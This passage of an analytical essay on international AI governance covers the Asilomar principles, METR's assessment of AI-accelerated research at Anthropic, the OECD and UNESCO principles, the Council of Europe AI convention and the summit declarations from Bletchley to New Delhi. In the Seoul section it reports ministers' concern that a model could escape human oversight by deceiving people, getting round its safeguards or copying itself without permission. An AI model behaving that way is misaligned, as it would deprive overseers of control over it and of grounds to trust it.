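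The strongest evidence that the Asilomar principles influenced later texts is direct quotation. Both California resolutions reproduced the full list, and the 2023 pause letter quoted the principle on the importance of advanced AI. The evidence of wider influence is weaker. The Future of Life Institute describes the principles as "broadly recognized as formative" for later efforts, and Blue and Hogan cite a 2020 review of AI principles for Asilomar's agenda-setting role, but neither traces wording from Asilomar into another document. Shared themes such as safety and privacy prove little, because the Asilomar organisers compiled their first draft from existing reports that later drafters could also have used.

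The committee's analysis of ACR 96 listed four other California AI bills as related, on matters such as an inventory of the state's automated decision systems. It didn't trace any of them to the 2018 resolution.

### Cooperation between developers

Whether the principles changed anyone's conduct is a separate question. Four of them concern subjects on which much has happened since 2017.

The race avoidance principle tells teams developing AI to "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Some later events fit its spirit. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. Other leading companies followed with their own versions, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts, though this was closer to imitation than cooperation. In July 2026 an open letter asked the American government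 to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI development. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) cites a count of 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, who presumably thought that developers were not yet cooperating well enough. In September 2026 several leading companies backed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

Nobody could prove that a company had broken the principle, though. A single joint workshop might count as active cooperation, and "corner-cutting" means little without an agreed standard, which the principle doesn't set.

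Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a promise that was much easier to check. The company ranks safeguards by level, and it promised to define the fourth level by the time it had a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, because evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete reported the same day that the company had not publicly defined the fourth level. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024, and later added that the current version specified which capabilities would require the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered the tests that would warn of those capabilities. The two were disagreeing about the contents of documents that any reader could check.

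### Autonomous weapons

The full text of principle 18 is "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed the list, told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that the world's militaries were already in an arms race. If he was right, it was too late to avoid one when the institute published the principle.

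By November 2026 campaigners were citing growing reports that armed forces were testing and deploying autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Governments had by then discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate one.

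The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate for those negotiations. Experts instead have two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating binding rules, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed such rules. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

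The conference's agreement threshold helps explain the result. The 163 states make up about 84% of the UN's members, but decisions under the weapons convention need consensus. That share would also have fallen short of the 90% that the Asilomar organisers required.

An arms race can happen without any state breaking principle 18, since each can blame the others, as Dan Weld said. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would at least make clear what a state must not do. Enforcing it would still be difficult. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information doesn't always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

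### AI that improves AI

The principle on recursive self-improvement is more exact. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". By 2026, AI was doing part of the work of building its successors.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the most detailed outside assessment of this on 5 November 2026. It takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. Over about eleven weeks, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They compared how fast the company's models improved on a combined index of benchmarks before and after October 2025.

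The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It added that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising, according to extracts quoted in the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It very roughly estimated that 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Without that help, Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before, if the contributions simply add together.

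The AI systems were mostly assisting people. METR did not think they could yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The index may also exaggerate progress, because it measures tasks that are easy to grade. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said AI made them about twelve times as productive, because people had answered quickly and an individual's speedup is not the same as the whole company's.

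In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its Claude models wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its products and that AI was making its research significantly faster. It did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That is compatible with METR's estimate, because METR compared the company with its own past. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone, which is below the twofold speed-up that Anthropic doubted.

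Even so, METR, which had also read a private version of the August report, concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. In a May review, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, partly because the staff survey behind that conclusion was weak evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's November conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was hard to say exactly how much. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement must be "pursued very carefully, if at all".

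Whether a company has broken the principle depends largely on the words "designed" and "strict". Anthropic can say that it designed Claude as a general-purpose assistant, which its staff also use for research. A critic could answer that the company as a whole, people and models together, is the self-improving system. OpenAI would find Anthropic's defence harder to use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI is working towards an AI researcher by March 2028, and that system would be designed to do research.

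As for "strict" measures, Anthropic let outsiders examine its data, which the principle doesn't specifically require. But METR could only observe, and before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removal, saying the material was commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. His reasons may be good, but the public has to take METR's word for much of the assessment, and Hibbard didn't want to rely on that sort of trust.

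Anthropic's safety policy is easier to test than the Asilomar principle because it sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, the company appeared to have crossed it. The Asilomar principle can't be tested in a comparable way until someone defines "strict".

### Superintelligence for everyone's benefit

The common good principle allows developers to build superintelligence only "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". No developer had built superintelligence by December 2026, so strictly speaking the principle did not yet apply to anyone. It might also cover companies working towards superintelligence, but their finances alone don't settle whether they comply. Chan and Huamani reported in November that Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest public share sale in history. Such a sale gives investors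 a claim on the company's profits, but a company can enrich its shareholders and still benefit people everywhere, as a drug company can when its medicines cure people all over the world.

The principle is mostly about developers' intentions, and developers can nearly always say that they intend to benefit everyone. Perhaps the only clear breach would be an open admission, such as a government announcing that it was building superintelligence to dominate its neighbours. By contrast, an accountant could check whether a developer had followed a rule to pay a fixed share of its profits into an international fund.

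### Whether signing changed what anyone did

There is little evidence that the principles changed conduct on any of these subjects. Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed the list and went on to run companies that do safety research, but both had accepted invitations to a conference on the subject, so they were presumably interested already. The same problem affects most of the early signatories, because people usually agree with a statement before they sign it and might have acted the same way without signing.

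Blue and Hogan cite Google's firing of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who studied AI ethics there, as a sign that well-meaning principles fail to change industry practice. One dispute at one company can't establish that about principles in general, although it fits poorly with the Asilomar principle on a research culture of "cooperation, trust, and transparency".

The Future of Life Institute, which published the principles, has the best claim to have acted on them. It says they guide its work on AI, and in September 2026 it helped sponsor a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. But it had organised an open letter against such weapons in 2015, two years before the principles.

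## The OECD and UNESCO principles adopted by governments

In May 2018, sixteen months after the Asilomar conference, an OECD committee of government officials agreed to have experts work out principles for AI. The Future of Life Institute had needed only willing signatories for the Asilomar principles, but the OECD wanted a text that governments would accept as their own policy.

### How the OECD wrote its list

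More than fifty experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 and gave the committee a final paper. Officials turned it into a draft recommendation, consulted other parts of the organisation and approved the draft at a special meeting in mid-March. Ministers adopted it in the OECD Council on 22 May, a year after the work began. The OECD calls this process participatory, and the experts came from many fields, but government officials controlled the wording for the last three months.

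The Recommendation has five values-based principles for everyone involved with AI and five policy recommendations for governments.

| Principles for everyone | Recommendations to governments |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, well-being and sustainability | Invest in AI research |
| The rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Help build the data, computing and networks that AI needs |
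| Transparency and explainability | Adapt rules so that developers can test and deploy trustworthy AI |
| Robustness, security and safety | Train people and prepare for changes in work |
| Accountability | Cooperate internationally |

Some of these principles are more specific than their headings. Under the transparency principle, people harmed by an AI system should get enough information to challenge its output. The accountability principle covers keeping track of the data and decisions behind a system, so that people can investigate what it did.

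In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's. Those three countries don't belong to the OECD, so the principles reached governments that had no vote in it. The OECD's notes on the Recommendation say the leaders "welcomed" the principles, while its later review says they "endorsed" them. In either case, no G20 country took on a legal duty.

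The OECD has since revised the text twice. In November 2023 the Council changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate text and images. In May 2024 it added passages on misinformation, deliberate misuse and the environment. It also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

At that point the OECD principles had 47 adherents: the OECD's 38 members, eight other countries and the European Union. The OECD website gives the same total, which is probably out of date. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 as one of ten non-member adherents, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). If the ten include the EU, the total is 48. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, lists the EU separately,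 which makes 49.

### UNESCO's list and its country assessments

UNESCO started later and involved many more governments. In 2020 its director-general appointed 24 experts to write a first draft. Government representatives negotiated the text in 2021, and the General Conference adopted it on 23 November that year. All 193 member states approved it, according to UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025).

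The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, took no part in UNESCO's unanimous vote because it had left the organization at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023, but announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

The UNESCO Recommendation states that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, which is more specific than anything in the OECD's ten points. China, often accused of both, voted for the Recommendation. Because each state applies it voluntarily, a government could approve that statement without changing what its police do.

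UNESCO then had to find out how prepared its members were to apply the text. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* explains how its staff, advised by another group of experts, turned the Recommendation's themes into indicators and divided the work of each assessment between UNESCO and the country being assessed. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, quotes UNESCO as saying it had worked with "nearly 60 countries", mostly in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. That is a little under a third of UNESCO's members. Bangladesh's report came out in November 2025, and India launched its own at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

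### Governments and invited experts as voters

At Asilomar, about 150 people gave their own views, and a principle needed 90% support. The OECD's threshold is much higher because it works by consensus, so one determined member out of 38, less than 3% of the membership, can hold up a text. UNESCO's constitution lets a simple majority approve a recommendation, but its members kept negotiating until nobody voted against the text. They had a practical reason, since a government can ignore a voluntary text if it loses the vote.

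Some text probably survived such strict thresholds because diplomats negotiate over disagreements. A principle that failed to reach 90% at Asilomar dropped off the list, but when a government objects to a sentence, diplomats rewrite it or offer that government something elsewhere in the text. They then approve the document as a whole. It is unclear whether anyone at Asilomar accepted all 23 principles, but every government in the room accepted the complete text, though some surely disliked parts of it.

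The voters' authority also differed. A computer scientist who supported the Asilomar principle on privacy could change her own research, while a minister who approves the OECD's version has a civil service to carry it out and often a parliamentary majority to pass laws. But a minister has to consider the country's industry and allies, whereas a scientist can vote for what she believes. UNESCO's voters included unelected governments, which complicates any claim that they spoke for the world's people.

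### From an OECD definition to binding law

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the clearest example of non-binding wording that was later used in texts intended to be legally binding. The 2019 version referred to "human-defined objectives" and listed predictions, recommendations and decisions as a system's outputs. It suited a program that scores loan applications, but was an awkward fit for a chatbot that writes poems and whose objectives partly emerge from training.

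The OECD's digital policy committee approved a new definition of AI on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported that commentators already expected the EU to use it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, in May 2024. The EU's AI Act followed in June.

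The table compares the three definitions.

| Element | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | Same | Same |
| Purpose | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Same | Same |
| What it does | "infers" from its input how to generate outputs | Same | Same |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Same | Same |
| Effect of the outputs | They "can influence" physical or virtual environments | Same | They "may influence" them |
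| Autonomy | A separate sentence notes that systems vary | Part of the test: "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | As in the OECD text |
| Adapting after release | The same sentence notes that systems vary | A system "may exhibit" it | As in the OECD text |

Apart from writing out "artificial intelligence", the convention changes only "can" to "may", which seems unlikely to include or exclude any system. The AI Act makes a bigger change. The OECD and the convention mention autonomy in a second sentence, as an observation about AI systems in general, but the European Commission's *Article 3* moves it into the definition itself, using a phrase that the OECD had used in 2019 and then dropped. A lawyer could therefore argue that a system with no autonomy falls outside the Act. The same argument wouldn't work for adaptiveness, because "may exhibit" makes it optional.

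Software that learns from employers' past hiring to rank job applicants is an AI system under all three texts, because it takes in CVs, infers from them how to rank people, and produces recommendations that affect who gets an interview. A program that sorts the same CVs by surname probably isn't one, because it follows a rule that somebody wrote and infers nothing.

The definition determines which products the rest of the law applies to. The AI Act classes certain recruitment systems as high risk, which gives their makers duties on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. A company that shows its product is not an AI system has none of these duties. The EU has postponed the duties to December 2027 at the earliest, The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

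The EU's lawmakers kept their definition close to the OECD's for legal certainty, international convergence and wide acceptance, according to the European Commission's *Recital 12*, part of the Act's introductory text. Company representatives also argued for a clear, narrow definition in line with the OECD's during the negotiations over the convention, according to Hoxtell. The wording of the EU's definition matches the OECD's almost exactly, and the lawmakers stated that they meant to align it with the work of international organisations. This is better evidence of influence than shared themes like safety and privacy.

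The same wording can still come to mean different things in EU law and in the convention. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) advise against applying the EU definition mechanically, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret that definition authoritatively. The court has no jurisdiction over the convention. The convention's parties would discuss what their version means at their own meetings, and national judges would apply it.

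### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Framework Convention is often called the first binding international treaty on AI, but so far it binds hardly anyone. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports.

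The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified but is not a member state, so four more parties must ratify, including at least three member states. Until then, signatories' only duty under the general law of treaties is not to defeat the convention's object and purpose.

Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* ("Signing is easy, complying is harder", 2026) presents the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for the delay. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It is a treaty, but so far it mostly lets governments express support for rules based on human rights. Signing improves their reputation immediately. Ratifying may require a vote in parliament and new laws, and some governments may hesitate to accept limits before their competitors do, like the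 companies in the two-laboratory example.

Hoxtell, of the Berlin think tank Global Public Policy Institute, has written a detailed independent account of how governments negotiated the text. The 46 member states had votes. The United States did not, but it dominated the talks together with the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU. The 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry could attend the plenary sessions, but governments excluded them from the group that drafted the treaty to speed up the work and stop leaks.

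The negotiators mostly accepted weaker rules so that more governments would sign. The Commission wanted the convention to cover private companies unless a state opted out. American negotiators, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, refused because Congress had passed no law they could rely on. The United States did want the convention to cover national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree to this, so the convention left it out.

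The final text (Council of Europe, 2024) applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on the AI Act. Every party must therefore address private companies in some way, but it can choose to do very little.

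The convention also generally exempts research on systems that nobody can yet use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a far more capable model, or use AI to speed up its own research, largely outside the treaty. Parties must consider whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but that decision concerns the form the technology takes more than how fast it develops.

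Compliance would depend on reports that governments write about themselves, the first due within two years of joining and others periodically after that. ICT4Peace objects in *The first international treaty on AI governance* that the treaty sets no common template for these reports and no fixed schedule for the parties' meetings. The treaty leaves the format of reports to the parties, so they could agree on a template later. The first countries to ratify will therefore have a good deal of influence over how strict the system becomes.

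### Policies and results

The OECD follows up its Recommendation mainly by counting policies. Twice a year it invites officials in about 70 jurisdictions to report their governments' AI policies. The OECD (2024) counted 1,020 initiatives in January 2024, of which 850 came from the EU and the 46 countries that then adhered to the Recommendation. Of those adherents, 41 had a national AI strategy and three were writing one. Only a few countries had a strategy in 2017.

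These figures show that governments have been active on AI, but not that the OECD was the cause. Governments could hardly have ignored AI between 2017 and 2024, whatever the OECD did. Adherents and the EU reported about 18 initiatives each, while the other jurisdictions averaged about seven. But adherents are mostly rich countries with large administrations, which would probably have produced more policies anyway.

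The review gives better evidence when it names specific cases where the principles affected what officials wrote. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on them for their national strategies, Denmark and Ireland put them into guidelines for public bodies, and Britain's AI principles reflect them. Some governments also told the OECD that the principles were so general that they were hard to turn into practical measures. Few governments answered some parts of the OECD's questionnaire, and the review's chart of the risks that governments see in advanced AI uses only seven replies.

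A policy that mentions a principle may not improve results. If a government publishes guidelines on fair hiring software, the OECD can add them to its database as an initiative. To find out whether the guidelines helped anyone, researchers would have to measure how often the software wrongly rejected qualified applicants before and after publication, and compare the change with that in a similar country without guidelines. To credit the OECD, they would also need some reason to think the government wouldn't have issued the guidelines without it. The OECD wrote that arrangements for monitoring and evaluating national strategies were "still rare".

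UNESCO's count has the same weakness. A readiness assessment covers matters such as laws and institutions, and a country can be well prepared and still do nothing. When Ghana launched its assessment, officials expected it to inform a national AI strategy, according to CADE's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy*. The strategy would be a second step, and applying it to, say, a welfare agency's software would be a third. UNESCO counts nearly 60 countries it has worked with, and some of them may not have got past the first step. These assessments may matter most in countries with few specialists, where a government might otherwise have nothing to start from.

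Outside evaluations don't help much with this question. One in 2023 found that people think highly of the OECD's standards, but it covered the organisation's standards in general, and a good reputation doesn't show that they had an effect. Hoxtell expects the convention's exemptions to limit what it achieves, but the treaty hasn't started to operate, so there are no results to check that forecast against.

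### Vague wording and shared definitions

Critics argue that consensus among states produces vague text, and the OECD Recommendation contains many examples. The phrase "as appropriate" appears seven times in its ten points. Under one point, mechanisms for overriding a harmful system should be in place "as appropriate", but the text doesn't specify who decides when that is. Civil society groups, including AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decisions, similarly warned that leaving private companies out of the convention could make it largely symbolic.

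UNESCO's sentence on social scoring shows that governments can agree unanimously on clear wording, but it didn't bind them. They seem to accept such wording when it is voluntary and soften it when it might bind them, as they did with the convention's wording on companies.

Defenders of the non-binding principles can reply that shared definitions make later laws easier to write and to obey. If ten countries each defined AI differently, a company selling the same hiring software in all ten would need ten legal opinions to find out whether the product counted as AI. With one definition, it might need only one opinion, plus a check on how each country's courts read the definition. Legislators also save time by starting from wording that dozens of governments have already accepted.

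This is a good argument for definitions, but it doesn't extend easily to obligations. Governments can agree on what an AI system is without giving anything up, because the definition doesn't commit them to any action. The convention's negotiators had the OECD's definition and still fought over companies and national security.

One obligation does appear in some form in both the OECD principles and the convention, although nobody has shown that the convention's drafters took it from the OECD. Under the OECD's transparency principle, people "should" get information that lets them challenge an AI system's output. The convention's wording is stronger, since parties "shall" adopt measures to make sure that people can contest decisions and complain to an authority, but its scope is narrower because it covers only remedies that a state's existing international obligations already require.

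Soft law is also easier to correct. In 2023, the OECD Council adopted the new definition just 23 days after the organisation's committee approved it, and no parliament had to ratify it. If the EU had put the 2019 wording into law, fixing it would have meant amending the Act. The AI Act and the convention now contain copies of the 2023 definition that do not change when the OECD changes the original. If developments in AI call for another revision, the OECD could again finish within weeks, while the EU would need new legislation and the convention's parties would have to agree on an amendment.

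## Summit declarations from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments can also agree on a text without going through a standing organisation. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The organisers capped attendance at 100 people representing 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Similar meetings followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each host set its own agenda, and each meeting ended with a declaration.

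### Bletchley's warning of catastrophe

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were most worried about cyberattacks and biotechnology. They also accepted that nobody fully understood what these models could do, which made the dangers hard to predict. New Zealand added its name a year later.

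The signatories' main commitment was to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" on these risks by building a shared scientific understanding of them and writing national policies to match. Governments would act "as appropriate", and their policies could differ with national circumstances. They assigned developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but gave nobody the power to enforce it.

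On the second day a smaller group discussed how to test new models. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China, along with executives from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

### Seoul's promise of thresholds

The same ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer and more specific statement. Both appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024).

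The ministers described two ways a model could pose severe risks. It might help terrorists or other groups outside government make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify "thresholds at which the level of risk" would be severe unless someone reduced it, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

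Thresholds make a promise easier to check. Suppose governments agreed that a model needed extra safeguards before release if it enabled biology students to plan a set of hazardous experiments that they could not plan with a search engine. Testers could give one group of students the model and another group a search engine, then compare their plans. If governments agree only that severe risks are unacceptable, every company can claim that its own model's risks are not severe.

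China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had also taken part at Bletchley, did not sign the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand did. The summits' most exact wording on severe risk therefore lacked the support of one of the two leading AI powers from the start. Sixteen AI companies also made their own commitments at Seoul.

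### Paris without the United States and Britain

The French government wanted a bigger and more cheerful event. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris in February 2025, and President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to attract investment in French AI. France put the total investment at more than €109 billion. CSIS points out that the meeting's size made consensus much harder to reach.

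Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the final statement, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Other counts are higher because some lists include more organisations. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), for example, has 73 entries, including the OECD, a French university and the AI company Hugging Face.

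The first of the signatories' six priorities was "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides". They also wanted AI to be good for workers and the environment, and they launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. They gave safety one paragraph of three sentences, in which they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity". They did not mention catastrophic harm or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then, though officials may have worked on thresholds elsewhere.

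Britain and the United States declined to sign. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The American government gave no official reasons, according to the Law Gazette, but CSIS reports that it disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

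In a speech setting out his government's general view, the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. But Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, still asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would encourage AI instead of strangling it.

If Britain and the United States refused for the reasons reported, a redraft could not easily have satisfied both. Firmer wording on global governance might have won over Britain, but it would have given the United States another reason to refuse.

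Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the British government disagreed with. A note on the statement limits it to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits, so it was never going to cover military questions. Britain still had a point, because the Bletchley declaration covered cyberattacks and biotechnology under the same limit, and the Paris text mentions neither. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, though UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the decision partly because it would help British firms work with American partners.

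Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had also joined the Bletchley declaration but were missing from the Paris list. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that several Bletchley countries besides Britain and the United States refused to sign.

### New Delhi brings the Americans back

About 300,000 people attended the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), which calls it more of a trade show than a policy conference. It was the first summit in the series held in a developing country, and India wanted to talk about spreading the benefits of AI.

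Reports disagree about how many signed the New Delhi Declaration because governments kept joining after the summit. The total on 21 February was 88, made up of the 86 countries and two international organisations that India's IT minister announced, as Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought it to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) also includes Colombia, which makes the final total 92. This consists of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries.

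Signatories pledged to "foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty" on how AI could serve humanity. They also listed several initiatives, including a charter on access to AI resources, a network of scientific institutions and a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems. The text describes the charter and the testing tools as "voluntary and non-binding" and the science network as voluntary. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. Signatories only "take note" of most of these initiatives, which does not oblige a government even to take part.

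India's negotiators had settled the wording before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that went to European officials on 10 February, nine days before the leaders' meeting, and it matches the final text almost word for word. The biggest gap was the list of signatories, which still had the placeholders "A", "B" and "C".

This time both Britain and the United States signed. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, had just told the meeting, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and advised other countries against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). A critic could say that his government then signed a symbolic text. Brookings more kindly sees the signature as a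 hint that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its position a year earlier. It had objected that the Paris statement had too little on national security, but the New Delhi text only recognises the importance of security in AI systems and of understanding AI's "potential security aspects". Either the government had lowered its standard or security was not its main reason for refusing to sign in Paris. The New Delhi text also has much less on global governance, so Britain had less to find unclear.

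Nigeria and Türkiye are the only Bletchley countries missing from the New Delhi list. South Africa, which signed in Paris, is missing too. The official list doesn't show whether these governments refused to sign, did not attend or never got round to signing.

### Did more signatures mean weaker wording?

The table sets out how each group of governments dealt with severe risk.

| Text | Signatories | Gravest harm described | What they agreed to do |
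|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28 countries, EU | "Catastrophic" harm | Study the risks together and write policies to suit them |
| Seoul, leaders | 10 countries, EU | Only a "broad range of risks" | Support safety institutes and joint research |
| Seoul, ministers | 27 countries, EU | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | Work out thresholds for severe risk |
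| Paris | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | Harm to "information integrity" | Keep addressing it |
| New Delhi | 90 countries, EU, one UN agency | None | Recognise voluntary testing tools and guidance |

"Risk" or "risks" appears 17 times in the Bletchley text, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration. The Bletchley text is longer, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

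After Seoul, the declarations with more signatories had weaker wording, but the number of signatories may not have been the cause. The smallest group, the ten countries and the EU whose leaders signed at Seoul, produced a vaguer text than the 27 countries whose ministers met the next day. This comparison isn't decisive, because leaders often leave details to ministers, but it does show that a small group doesn't always write a precise text.

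The Paris summit also had a host that wanted to promote AI, and a new American president had taken office since Seoul. Either change could have weakened the text even if the guest list had stayed the same. Two governments refused to sign the text even though it was weak, so the need for their signatures can't fully explain its weakness, although the French may have softened the wording hoping they would sign.

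The earlier signatories did not insist on their position either. Of the 27 countries that had planned to work on thresholds, 21 signed the Paris statement, which contained none. Those governments could have published a narrower, firmer declaration alongside it. The Seoul summit had produced two declarations with different signatories, and in Paris Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Ministers seem not to have wanted a firmer declaration enough to publish one.

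Agreeing that AI could cause a catastrophe commits a government to very little, as does agreeing on a definition of AI. This may explain why the Bletchley text, which may look like an exception, combined strong language with both American and Chinese support. Thresholds could have required governments to restrict their own companies. China dropped out when thresholds came up, and within a year the United States had lost interest.

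### The institutes and the scientific report

The summits also helped create organisations and a report that outlasted most of the declarations' wording. Around the time of Bletchley, Britain launched what the government told Parliament was the world's first AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models and researches their dangers. By May 2024 the United States, Japan and Singapore had launched their own, according to a UK government press release. The leaders of the ten countries and the EU who signed at Seoul then agreed to link such bodies in an international network that would share methods and information about models.

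Britain might have founded its institute without hosting a summit. The network depended more on the summits, because governments agreed on it at one of them. CSIS adds that around the time of the Paris summit, China announced its own response to calls for a safety institute, though it works differently from the British and American institutes.

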